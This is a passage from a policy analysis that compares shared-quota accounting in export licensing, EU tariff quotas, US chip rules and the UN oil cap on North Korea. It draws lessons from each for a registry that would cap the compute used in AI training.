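SweGrid's design relied on trust in the clusters. A cluster acted with the user's credentials, and Elmroth and colleagues acknowledged that nothing protected a project's account from a fraudulent cluster. This was probably safe among six public research centres. Elmroth and colleagues expected the centres, the users and the committee that awarded computing time all to want detailed usage records. Research centres also have little reason to hide the work they do for their users, since it helps justify their funding.

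A prepaid phone company has an even simpler reason to count accurately, because it earns money from each minute it deducts and an unreported minute is a free call. A cloud provider gets its money from the developer regardless of what the registry deducts. Once the cap is nearly used up, the provider could sell more by leaving some hours out of its reports. Customs systems, which also deduct from shared quotas, face a similar problem with traders who can gain from false declarations.

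A provider could also report too much compute. Some cloud companies train their own models, and one of them could slow a competitor by charging false hours to the competitor's licence. Elmroth and colleagues described a stricter version of their system in which the user and the cluster would both sign a contract with the price and the estimated running time, and the bank would refuse a hold without both signatures. A registry could similarly require the developer and the provider to sign each reservation. This would stop the provider from charging a licence without the developer's knowledge, but it wouldn't stop the two from agreeing to report too little.

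Mistakes also have different consequences. If a research project uses too many hours, the centre can lower the priority of its jobs for a while and let other projects catch up. If a prepaid customer overspends, the phone company loses the price of a few calls. A developer that exceeds its licence keeps the model it trained, even if the regulator deducts the excess from its next licence.

Finally, a prepaid customer can buy a second phone with its own balance, which the phone company willingly sells. Developer B did much the same in the earlier example by renting under four company names, which reservations can't prevent.

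## Export licences and EU tariff quotas reduced at customs

Customs authorities keep shared balances for traders, who may profit if the count is wrong. An export licence often allows its holder to ship a stated quantity or value of goods, and the holder may send them through many ports over several years. An EU tariff quota lets importers bring in a stated quantity of a product at a reduced duty, and importers in every member state share that quantity. In both systems, someone has to subtract each shipment from the right balance before anyone relies on that balance again.

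### Citing the licence in an export filing

Few US exports need a licence. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls licenses weapons and other military items. BIS licenses goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. The US also sets limits on AI chips, measured in processing performance.

Before licensed goods leave the United States, the exporter or its agent files a description of the shipment in a government database called the Automated Export System (AES). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities*, the exporter must cite the licence number and describe the item exactly as the licence does. A BIS licence is valid at any US port unless its terms specify otherwise, so an exporter could ship from Los Angeles on Monday and New York on Tuesday, and both shipments would have to count against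 the same licence balance.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *AES Partnership Agency Interfaces* (2006) describes a nationwide program that automatically subtracted the value of each shipment from the balance on a permanent State Department export licence, even when the goods left from a different port than the one holding the licence. The Automated Export System (AES) then sent the exporter the remaining balance. Exporters still had to deposit a copy of the licence at a port until the State Department began sending its licence data to customs every day, according to the agency's *Rule Waiver for Exporters to Deposit Permanent Export Licenses with CBP* (2015).

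Exporters of military goods must file at least 8 hours before departure by air or truck, and 24 hours before departure by ship or train. Customs may shorten this to 2 hours for an emergency flight. For some other exports, approved companies can complete their filings up to five days after the goods leave. BIS treats the need for one of its licences as a reason to refuse this option, which prevents late reports from making most licence balances inaccurate.

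Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licences came under the automatic system on 28 July 2016, partly because exporters had asked for the change. BIS's *Decrementing Export Licenses in the Automated Commercial Environment (ACE)* (2016) explains that the Automated Export System (AES) would show exporters how much value remained on a licence, and that the figure could be negative. The system kept an accurate count but did not block shipments, so an exporter that had used up its licence received a message and could still ship.

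The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding Basic Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) License Requirements* (2011) warned that busy exporters might overlook the AES message that a State Department licence had run out. AES classed the message as informational, which the Bureau's *Response Messages* defines as requiring no action.

BIS has since asked for filings that exceed a licence's limit to be blocked. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Update to AESTIR Appendix A*, AES was to reject any filing that took a BIS licence above 110 percent of its value from 25 September 2026. Until then, the exporter only had to check such a filing and correct it if necessary. If the change took effect on schedule, it came ten years after automatic counting began. A compute registry that followed the same path would record overruns in its first years without preventing them.

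### Licences that customs does not count

The automatic count covers only some licences. *Department of State Import and Export Electronic Filings for Licenses* (Rawls, 2017) describes the arrangements for State Department licences after new rules took effect at the end of 2016. The summary below draws on that document and the other agencies' accounts.

| Licence or approval | Who keeps the balance |
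|---|---|
| State Department, permanent exports of military goods | AES, nationwide by 2006 |
| State Department, temporary imports and exports | Customs systems, since the end of 2016 |
| BIS, physical goods | AES, since July 2016 |
| State Department, classified goods | Defense Security Service, as of 2017 |
| Military sales from government to government | Customs staff, from paper documents, as of early 2017 |
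| Treasury sanctions licences and nuclear licences | No automatic balance in the 2006 description, only a licence number |
| State Department, technical data | Mostly the exporter, in its own records |

In September 2016, AES also began checking that exporters had entered Treasury and government-sale case numbers in the right format, according to *Export License Number Validation for License Codes T10 and S94* (2016). The check catches typing errors, but an exporter could pass it with a licence that was already used up.

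Temporary licences have a further difficulty, because customs has to record the goods both leaving and returning. Rawls gives the example of an item worth $750 that goes abroad for $350 of repairs. If the importer declares it at $1,100 when it comes back, customs records $350 more coming in than went out. The importer can avoid this mismatch by listing the repair on a separate line. Counting objects would also avoid it, since one item left and one returned.

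### The 10 percent tolerance

Under 15 CFR 750.11 (eCFR, *Shipping tolerances*), the total value of all shipments on a BIS licence may exceed the licensed value by up to 10 percent. The exporter may not ship anything more once it has shipped the full licensed quantity. A licence can set a different tolerance, and special rules apply to goods in short supply.

Suppose a BIS licence covers 1,000 machines worth $10 million in total. The price may change before the exporter ships them all, but their combined value can't exceed $11 million.

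| Price per machine | Machines the exporter may ship | Total value | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 1,000 | $8,000,000 | Quantity |
| $10,800 | 1,000 | $10,800,000 | Quantity |
| $11,200 | 982 | $10,998,400 | Value |

At $11,200 each, the exporter needs a new licence for the last 18 machines. The $8,000 case is more awkward for the government, because the exporter has used up its quantity but still has $2 million left in its dollar balance. The new AES block compares values, so that check alone would let the exporter ship 375 more machines before reaching $11 million. BIS would have to notice the extra machines from the quantities in the filings.

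The State Department's rule, 22 CFR 123.23 in the eCFR, also lets exports exceed the licensed value by up to 10 percent, but not the licensed quantity. The excess cannot bring a sale of major defence equipment to $14 million, or a sale of other defence articles and services to $50 million, the sizes at which Congress must be notified. A licence for $13 million of major equipment could therefore be exceeded by just under $1 million, or 7.7 percent.

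An exporter that needs a larger quantity has to apply for a new licence, because it can't get the increase by amending the old one. The old licence ends after four years, or earlier if the exporter has shipped the full value or quantity.

A tolerance on value is reasonable when prices change between the application and the shipment. A compute cap in FLOP or chip-hours doesn't depend on prices, so the regulator would need to allow only for metering errors. A ten percent tolerance would be generous for those errors.

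### Two ports with two balances

Automatic subtraction works only if everyone uses the same balance. For years, US customs had no shared balance for the Foreign Military Sales program, through which the US government sells weapons and equipment to other governments. *Defense Exports* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found serious errors in how ports counted these shipments.

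One sales agreement can cover thousands of shipments. Customs guidance assigned each agreement to a single primary port, which was supposed to record all its shipments. But the export form did not identify the primary port, and one form listed seven ports. When the auditors compared the records of two ports, they found 67 agreements at both. For many of these, each port subtracted only the shipments it knew about. In one case, the first port's records showed nothing left on the agreement, while the second's showed $2.9 million.

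If two ports each start with the full value of a $10 million agreement and never compare records, exporters can ship $20 million. SweGrid used holds to prevent a similar mistake. A shared list would have been a much simpler remedy for the ports, but only three of the more than 100 kept an electronic database of these shipments, and none of those exchanged data with another system. At the other ports, customs officers subtracted shipments by hand on the backs of the forms.

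The starting figure could also be wrong. In one of the 16 sales that the auditors followed closely, the form listed the full price of the agreement, including administrative charges, instead of only the value of the goods for export. The remaining balance would then have been too high even if every subtraction had been correct.

Customs also kept accepting shipments under agreements the Defense Department had closed. The auditors checked the two ports' records against more than 2,600 closed agreements and found 22 with export forms filed after closure, in some cases ten years later. Exporters had made several shipments under six of them, including some of missile components. The Defense Department had closed one agreement before anyone placed an order, yet a freight company made 21 shipments under it. The Defense Department rarely sent the ports its list of closures, so they assumed an agreement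 was open as long as its balance was above zero.

GAO looked at only two ports, both among the ten busiest for these sales, so its figures can't show how common the errors were nationally. But the causes were general: paper records, no link between ports, and instructions that did not reach the staff. Customs headquarters issued a memorandum in 2004 on coordinating with the primary port, but the port officials whom the auditors met in July 2008 did not have it.

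The fixes were slow. GAO's web page for *Defense Exports* lists the recommendation on keeping shipments within an agreement's value as closed without implementation after more than five years. In June 2014, the Defense Department and customs were still discussing an electronic link. In early 2017, exporters still had to file the documents with customs, and Rawls expected automation that summer or autumn. The Defense Department did begin emailing a list of closed agreements every quarter. A compute registry would need to notify providers of a cancelled licence much sooner than that, because a provider could train on an old reservation for weeks.

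Exporters can also avoid a limit by splitting an order, the older equivalent of compute structuring. A State Department exemption lets them send spare parts up to a certain value without a licence. The eCFR text forbids exporters to split orders to stay below that value and allows no more than 24 shipments a year to the same end user. To enforce the ban on splitting, an official has to judge why the exporter placed several orders. If the exporter uses one name, the shipment limit is easier to enforce because the official only has to count shipments.

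### One quota for all EU customs authorities

An exporter has its licence to itself, but importers compete for an EU tariff quota. Once the quota has run out, they can still import the product, but they pay the ordinary duty. The European Commission keeps the balance, and national customs authorities send it requests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2447* (2015) sets out the procedure for quotas that it allocates in order of date:

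1. The importer asks for a share of the quota in its customs declaration.
2. National customs checks the request and the supporting documents, accepts the declaration, and sends the Commission the date and the exact quantity without delay.
3. The Commission allocates quantities on working days, starting with the earliest declarations. It must wait until at least the second working day after customs accepted a declaration.
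4. If requests from one date exceed the balance, each importer gets the same percentage of its request.
5. The Commission publishes the result in an electronic system that all the customs authorities share.

Customs must return any quantity that the Commission allocated by mistake or whose declaration customs later invalidates.

The order depends on the date, not the hour, so a declaration accepted in Lisbon at 4 p.m. has the same priority as one accepted in Helsinki at 9 a.m. on the same day. The two-day wait gives slower offices time to send their requests before the Commission divides what is left. Declarations from the first three days of January also count as one date, normally 3 January, so importers don't have to rush when annual quotas open.

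Customs usually doesn't need to hold the goods during this wait. If the importer misses the quota, it owes the extra duty. That debt becomes more likely as the quota fills, so under the regulation a quota becomes "critical" once importers have used 90 percent of it. Customs releases goods without security until then, but afterwards it can require a deposit or guarantee to cover the ordinary duty.

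A quota is critical from the day it opens if it lasts less than three months or had no equivalent in the previous two years. It also starts out critical if a recent equivalent ran out within its first three months or had a larger volume. The Commission thus uses past demand to predict which balances will fall too quickly for a warning at 90 percent to help.

### The last day of a quota

Suppose a quota has 300 tonnes left on Monday morning, and the ordinary duty is €200 a tonne higher than the quota rate. Customs authorities accept these requests during the week:

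| Date of acceptance | Country | Tonnes requested | Day of allocation | Tonnes allocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Netherlands | 120 | Wednesday | 120 |
| Tuesday | Germany | 200 | Thursday | 100 |
| Tuesday | Belgium | 100 | Thursday | 50 |
| Tuesday | Poland | 60 | Thursday | 30 |
| Wednesday | Italy | 80 | Friday | 0 |

Monday's importer gets its full request, which leaves 180 tonnes. Tuesday's importers request 360 tonnes in total, so each gets half of what it requested. The German importer pays the ordinary duty on its other 100 tonnes, which costs it an extra €20,000. The Italian importer gets nothing, although it declared its goods before the Commission had allocated the last of the quota.

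A late report can change these results. If French customs had also accepted a request for 60 tonnes on Monday but sent it only on Thursday morning, the Commission would fill it before Tuesday's requests. That would leave 120 tonnes for the other three importers, who would get a third of what they asked for instead of half. If the French request arrived on Friday, the quota would already be empty, and the French importer would get nothing despite the earlier date. A delay at one customs office can therefore reduce what either its own importer or others receive, but the Commission never allocates more than the balance.

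Customs lets certain importers declare goods by entering them in their own records. Under Article 236, *Tariff quota*, these importers request their share of the quota later, in a supplementary declaration. Until they do, the quota's balance may omit goods that have already entered the EU.

Customs can tolerate these delays because it can charge the ordinary duty later, but there is no equivalent remedy for compute. In the earlier example of 60,000 H100s at three providers, the developer uses 2.1 percent of its 10^26 FLOP cap each day. If the providers started work before the registry answered, and the registry took two working days, the developer would use 4.1 percent of the cap while it waited, or 8.2 percent if a weekend fell in between. A warning at 90 percent would come less than five days before the developer reached the cap. The Commission's method would suit a registry better if the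 providers waited for the allocation before starting, as they do when they reserve compute in advance.

When a quota is shared in proportion to requests, a trader that wants 100 tonnes and expects to get half of what it requests has a reason to ask for 200. The tariff quota limits this because each request must be tied to a declaration for actual goods. A developer could inflate a request for compute more easily, since nothing has to arrive at the data centre first.

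### Quotas with licences, and certificates shared between states

For some agricultural quotas, importers apply for a licence before they bring the goods in. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/761* (2020), still in force in 2026, governs these quotas. The Commission divides each quota among applicants in proportion to the quantities they request, so importers are more tempted to ask for too much than they are at the border. EU rules therefore limit the quantity an importer can apply for. For certain sensitive products, the limit depends on how much the importer has traded before, partly because traders had circumvented the earlier rules.

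A limit on each importer gives traders a reason to apply through several companies. The authorities then have to find out which applicants are connected, as a compute regulator would with Developer B. Taking past trade into account makes new shell companies less useful, because they have no trading record. A compute regulator could similarly grant large licences only to developers with an established record, but this would also exclude honest newcomers.

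The EU has planned another kind of shared balance for certificates that traders present at customs, such as those for animal products or organic food. Regulation 2022/2399, which creates the EU Single Window for customs, connects national customs systems with the EU databases that hold these certificates. When customs in one country releases part of the certified quantity, it reports the amount, and the system deducts it from the certificate. Customs in another country can then see what remains.

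If a certificate covers 100 tonnes and Dutch customs has released 60, German customs should refuse a claim for 50 because only 40 remain. But if both countries checked the certificate before either had reported a release, each would still see the full 100 tonnes.

The regulation required member states to connect their customs systems for a first group of certificates by 3 March 2025. A later stage, due in December 2031, will give traders a single national entry point for their documents. The scheme is therefore only partly in place in 2026, and designers of a compute registry can learn more from its design than from its results.

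### Counting goods and counting compute

Customs can stop a shipment that lacks the right papers because goods have to cross a border, but there is no similar checkpoint for GPU-hours. The nearest equivalent is the scheduler, the software a provider runs to assign chips to jobs. A registry would have to rely on every provider's scheduler, and providers gain from extra sales, unlike customs officers, who work for the government.

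An exporter can also count its goods before declaring them, whereas a developer can only estimate how long a job will run. Goods refused at customs can wait in a warehouse, usually at little cost, but if a registry refuses a running job more compute, thousands of expensive chips may stand idle while the developer sorts out the paperwork.

Above all, goods still exist after they are counted, so someone can inspect or weigh them again. In 2006, the US Defense Department mistakenly sent Taiwan parts for nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries. According to GAO, Taiwanese officials reported in 2007 that the batteries had not arrived, but the department did not realise what it had sent until 2008. Its records had failed to show the mistake for more than a year, but the parts could still be identified. A finished training run leaves a model and some logs, from which an auditor can estimate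 the compute but can't count the operations again.

US export rules treat goods and information differently for much the same reason. BIS doesn't require an AES filing for exports made electronically. Under a State Department agreement to share technical data, the exporter reports when the exports begin and generally doesn't have to file later ones. It keeps records of them and must provide those records if the department asks.

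## US chip rules counted in processing performance, 2025 to 2026

AI chips are goods, so a government can count them when they are sold or shipped. Since January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published three rules that limit how many AI chips a company may receive or how much chip capacity it may rent out. The first was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. The second, in January 2026, covered sales to China, and the third, in November 2026, covered chips that Chinese companies use remotely. None of them caps the compute in a training run, but they are the closest that law has come to a shared limit on AI compute, and each had to assign someone to do the counting.

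### Total processing performance

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The H100 reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it performs about twice as many operations per second, but the rate is multiplied by 8 instead of 16, so the TPP is almost the same. A regulator that counts in TPP therefore doesn't have to choose between the two peak rates that made DeepSeek-V3's run hard to measure.

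Total processing performance (TPP) measures what a chip could do at full speed. An H100 has 15,824 TPP whether it is new or has run constantly for three years. BIS applies its strictest chip controls to chips with at least 4,800 TPP, and to those with at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area is high enough.

The table converts the main limits into H100s and shows how long that many chips would need to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak.

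| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule: one data centre or linked group | 12 million | 758 | 386 days |
| Diffusion Rule: one recipient, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 172 days |
| Diffusion Rule: one approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 7 days |
| Diffusion Rule: one country, to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 6 days |
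| Diffusion Rule: one approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 22 hours |

BIS probably set some of these figures by choosing a round number of H100s and multiplying by 15,825, the TPP of each chip. 633 million TPP is exactly 40,000 H100s, and 5.064 billion is exactly 320,000.

### Which balance the Diffusion Rule charged

The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally receive chips in those places without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The existing strict controls continued for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Every other country got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.

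BIS justified the worldwide requirement partly by citing reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It wanted the other countries to have enough chips for any model below the frontier, but too few to train the most advanced ones.

A buyer in one of those countries could draw on different balances, depending on the size of its order and whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved the buyer. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a BIS page of questions and answers, explains this with an imaginary company, ABC. While ABC has no special approval, BIS counts any TPP it licenses for ABC against the host country's balance. If ABC obtained a licence for 20,000 H100s, that balance would fall by 316 million TPP, leaving about 474 million for all the other unapproved buyers there to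 share.

BIS could also approve ABC as a "national validated end user", a data-centre company that had agreed to security conditions. ABC would then need no more licences, and its new chips would count towards its own allocation in that country. It is unclear from the answer how the first 20,000 chips would then be counted. If they stayed on the country's balance and also counted as part of ABC's installed capacity, BIS would count them twice.

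BIS tracked country allocations itself, deducting the TPP when it approved a licence and before the chips moved, much as SweGrid's bank placed a hold before a job began. Each application had to include a purchase order or similar contract for the actual quantity, and a licence would generally last only a year. These conditions discouraged buyers from reserving TPP for orders they didn't intend to complete. BIS would still have needed to return the TPP from licences that expired unused.

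BIS planned a public dashboard showing each country's allocation and the TPP licensed so far. A supplier could have used it to check whether a large order was likely to fit, which providers could not do under most proposals for compute caps. But the dashboard would have counted licences, while the limit applied to chips installed in the country. The web page also gave a starting date of 1 January 2025, while the rule gave 13 January. The 12-day difference was probably harmless, but two agencies keeping separate balances could disagree over any chips licensed in between.

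Chips that failed, moved elsewhere or got lost no longer counted. That makes sense for a limit on installed capacity, but it creates an awkward incentive, because if smugglers took 5,000 H100s out of a country and the owner reported them as lost, the country could import another 5,000. A compute cap avoids this problem because operations already performed still count toward it.

### How a supplier could know what others had shipped

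Small buyers could avoid the licence process through an exception for up to 26.9 million TPP, or 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year. The limit applied to the buyer's total under the exception from all suppliers. This is very similar to a developer using several cloud providers under one cap, except that the limit was on chips.

Before shipping, each supplier had to obtain a certificate from the buyer stating that the buyer had not reached the limit and that the new order would not take its total over the limit. The suppliers didn't share a running total, so they relied on the buyer's own count.

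Suppose a buyer has received 1,000 H100s this year and orders 600 more from each of two suppliers on the same day. Each order alone would bring the total to 25.3 million TPP, so the buyer could give both suppliers a certificate that looked correct. Together, the orders would bring it to 34.8 million, 29 percent over the limit. Neither supplier could have discovered the excess from its own records.

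BIS could have discovered an overshoot afterwards. Suppliers had 30 days after each export to send BIS the certificate, and they also had to give notice of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The buyer had to notify BIS when it reached the annual limit. BIS would have had the records to calculate every buyer's total, but some would have arrived a month after the chips. BIS could have prevented the overshoot by letting suppliers reserve part of the limit before they shipped.

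Suppliers could use the exception only for direct sales to the chips' final owner. By excluding distributors, BIS avoided the resale problem that complicates cloud audits. But the limit applied to each calendar year's deliveries, so a buyer could receive 1,700 H100s on 31 December and another 1,700 the next day. It also applied to each owner separately, so sister companies might have tried to claim a full allowance each, as Developer B did by renting under four names.

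### Allowances for approved companies

The limits for national validated end users rose every quarter until 2027. Each company could have 40,000 H100s in a country at the start of 2025, 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these numbers to keep each company about 12 months behind the cluster needed for the most advanced models.

Several approved companies could operate in one country, each with its own allowance. Three of them together could have held 960,000 H100s there in 2027, while all the unapproved buyers shared a country allocation of 49,900. That allocation therefore did not limit the country's total compute. It mainly gave large buyers a reason to seek approval and accept the security conditions.

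Companies based in the United States or its 18 partner countries could become "universal" validated end users. Universal users could place no more than 25 percent of their worldwide AI capacity outside these countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. A US company also had to keep at least half of its capacity in the United States.

A US company with a million H100s could install 70,000 of them in a country subject to the 7 percent limit. If it then sold 200,000 of its US chips, those 70,000 would be 8.75 percent of its total, and it could install no more in that country. Only the company would know its worldwide total from day to day, and BIS made it responsible for staying within the percentages. BIS prevented one way of splitting the count by including chips owned by parent companies and subsidiaries in the total.

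None of these arrangements was tested in practice, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which companies would have had to follow from 15 May. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reports protests from industry and from US allies and partners. Exporters still needed licences for advanced chips going to companies based in China and the other embargoed countries, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). In November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the allocations.

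### Half of what US customers receive

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It relaxed the policy on exports from the United States to China and Macau for chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS had presumed that it would refuse these licences. It would now consider each application if the exporter met several conditions, one of which was a quantity limit:

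shipments to China and Macau ≤ 50% × shipments to US customers

The limit applies to each product separately and is based on the number of chips for use in the United States. If US customers have received 400,000 H200s, China and Macau may receive 200,000. If the US figure rises to 600,000, the limit rises to 300,000. The H200 has about the same processing speed as the H100, so 200,000 of them have roughly 3.2 billion TPP, four times the Diffusion Rule's allocation for an ordinary country.

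This moving limit fits the policy's aim of keeping US customers ahead in supply. It gives much less certainty about how much compute China will have, because the manufacturer can raise the limit by selling more chips at home. The limit could also stop growing for reasons unrelated to China, for example if US customers stop buying H200s because a newer chip is available.

The exporter keeps the count. When it applies for a licence, it reports its US shipments and certifies that shipments to China and Macau will stay below half that total. BIS has committed to checking these certifications routinely, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, few enough for officials to compare the totals by hand.

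Compliance with the limit is easiest to check if one manufacturer makes all the sales. But a server company might also export the same chip, and it may not know how many the manufacturer has shipped directly. If both used the same US total of 400,000 and counted only their own exports to China, each might think it could ship 200,000, and together they would send 400,000, twice the limit. BIS could prevent this by adding up the licences for each product before approving another.

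The rule also requires an independent US laboratory to check the chips' performance before every shipment. The laboratory may test a representative sample, since chips of the same model should perform alike. An auditor couldn't sample training runs this way, because they differ too much.

TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can read its memory, which matters a lot for generating text. The January rule therefore adds a memory speed limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second. A regulator that used TPP alone would treat the H200 and the H100 as nearly equal, although the H200's faster memory makes it better at some work.

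### Chips that customers use from abroad

Limits on shipments do little if a company can rent the same chips in another country. BIS had regarded cloud computing as outside its export rules since 2009 and confirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that would have needed a licence to be shipped to China.

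The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed part of this gap from 19 November 2026 by controlling what advanced chips are used for. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer the chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The requirement also covers access by companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, and it applies whether access is direct or indirect.

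In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. The rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including who owns them.

Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 5,000 H100s and tells the seller that 1,000 of them will serve a Chinese company. Those 1,000 chips have 15.8 million TPP, so the seller needs a licence. If the data centre has no such customer at the time of the sale but signs one a year later, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the licence. The operator therefore has to keep count for as long as it uses the chips.

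BIS is less clear about which customers the operator should add together. It refers in one passage to significant compute for "an entity" and in others to compute for companies. If ten Chinese customers each rent 200 H100s, each has less than 3.2 million TPP, but together they have 31.6 million. The operator would need a licence if the threshold applied to the group, but not if it applied to each customer separately.

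The rule doesn't require a licence for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A customer with 2,000 H100s might say that 1,400 run recommendations and 600 train other models. If the operator could subtract the exempt chips, the remaining 600 would count as 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. The operator would then have to check what the customer was running, as a provider would under a cap that exempted inference.

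### Linked data centres

The 12 million TPP threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid it just by dividing a customer's chips among connected buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked when their networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data so that they function as a whole.

For example, a company might provide a Chinese customer with 500 H100s in Tokyo and another 500 in Osaka. Each site supplies 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the company must add them together, and the total of 15.8 million requires a licence. If they share only the customer, they may count separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to work out whether the sites count as linked and whether to separate the compute that serves such customers from the rest.

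As Morrison Foerster summarises it, the definition depends on how the sites work together and does not mention who owns them. Two companies that connected their data centres to run one customer's training job might have to add their capacity together. Four unrelated companies that each rented chips to the same customer without connecting their systems probably would not. This reading is uncertain, and Morrison Foerster lists how capacity is added up among the issues companies should consider raising with BIS.

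If BIS doesn't add up the TPP of unrelated operators, a customer could rent 11 million TPP from each of four operators. The total of 44 million TPP equals about 2,780 H100s. Those chips could complete DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in 40 days if each ran as fast as the chips in DeepSeek's own run and the customer could divide the work efficiently. The same job would take 146 days on 758 H100s. None of the four operators would need a licence, so BIS would have no applications from which to work out the customer's total.

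Developer B in the earlier example, which used 35,200 H100s at four providers, would need at least 47 unlinked data centres to stay at or below the threshold of 12 million TPP at each site. A rule with such a low threshold can discourage compute structuring without a shared registry, but only by customers whom the operators correctly identify as based in a restricted country.

The operators also have little time to find them. A data centre that was already providing more than the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to continue the service, or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so BIS may still be considering objections to how it adds up capacity when companies have to comply.

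### The arguments over the November rule

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents the rule as a way to stop customers from evading existing controls through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) In the rule, BIS argues that companies in restricted countries could use rented chips to develop weapons and conduct cyberattacks just as they could with their own. This is a good argument for treating rented and owned chips alike, but it doesn't justify the specific figure of 12 million TPP.

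BIS also wants to stop chips from leaving the countries where buyers declared they would use them. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that US-based companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. These reports could help BIS track the number of chips in each country, but unlike the Diffusion Rule, this requirement sets no national allocation from which to subtract them.

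Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable, and the 2009 and 2014 positions may help data-centre companies that relied on them. The firm also expects the rule to have major consequences for chip designers and manufacturers, because it tightens checks on advanced chips made for designers in restricted places.

Others have questioned how the government wrote the rule. BIS attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This doesn't show that the threshold is wrong, but BIS will have to decide which data centres are linked and whose capacity to count. It would be better placed to make those decisions if its own specialists had designed the test.

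### Counting capacity and counting use

A limit on capacity is easier to check than a compute cap because the chips last. The seller has an invoice for each chip, a laboratory can test a sample, and an inspector who doubts the records can visit the building and count them. A late report also does less damage, because the chips are probably still there a month after delivery.

However, a limit on capacity does not account for how long the chips run. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for one day has access to 15.8 million TPP and performs 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP at 40 percent of the 16-bit peak. A customer that rents 700 for a year stays below 12 million TPP but performs 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 256 times as much. A country could have stayed within its Diffusion Rule allocation while its chips performed 10^26 FLOP every 59 days.

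The November rule is also harder to verify by inspection than a limit on installed chips. An inspector can count all 5,000 H100s in a data centre, but the number available to Chinese customers exists only in the operator's records and can change within minutes. To check that number, BIS would need to know who each customer was, how many chips it could use and whether the operator had linked them to chips elsewhere. If the operator also reported when each rental began and ended, BIS could calculate the chip-hours and limit those instead.

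## The United Nations cap on refined oil for North Korea

Unlike the US chip rules, the United Nations cap on refined oil for North Korea depends on figures from other governments, because many countries may supply the oil and all draw on one yearly total. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017), adopted after a North Korean missile test, set that total at 500,000 barrels. The arrangement has almost the same structure as one developer renting from several clouds under one licence. North Korea also wants more oil than the cap allows, as a developer near its cap would want more compute.

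### Reports every thirty days

The resolution bans supplies of refined petroleum to North Korea and then exempts a limited amount:

1. Every 30 days, a state that supplies refined oil reports the amount to the Council's sanctions committee and names all the parties to the sale.
2. The committee publishes the totals by month and source country, and updates them as reports arrive.
3. The committee's secretary notifies all states when the year's total reaches 75 percent of the cap, and again at 90 percent.
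4. At 95 percent, or 475,000 barrels, the secretary tells them to stop supplying at once for the rest of the year.

The count restarts each January. The arrangement has a common total, a public record and a stopping rule, but suppliers don't have to reserve part of the cap before they ship. The last 5 percent of the cap is the only margin for deliveries that the committee hasn't yet heard about.

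That margin is small. Radio Free Asia's *US warns of Russia-North Korea refined petroleum trade* quotes a White House adviser who said that Russia had shipped more than 165,000 barrels in March 2024. At that rate, Russia would ship 25,000 barrels in less than five days. If the reported total were just below 475,000 barrels, the next 30-day report could raise it to about 635,000, 27 percent over the cap, even if every state reported honestly and on time.

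### Tonnes against barrels

China and Russia were the only countries that reported any supplies, and according to Malay Mail (2020) they did so in tonnes. The resolution sets a separate limit for crude oil of 4 million barrels or 525,000 tons, which works out at 7.62 barrels per ton. It does not give the limit for refined products in both units.

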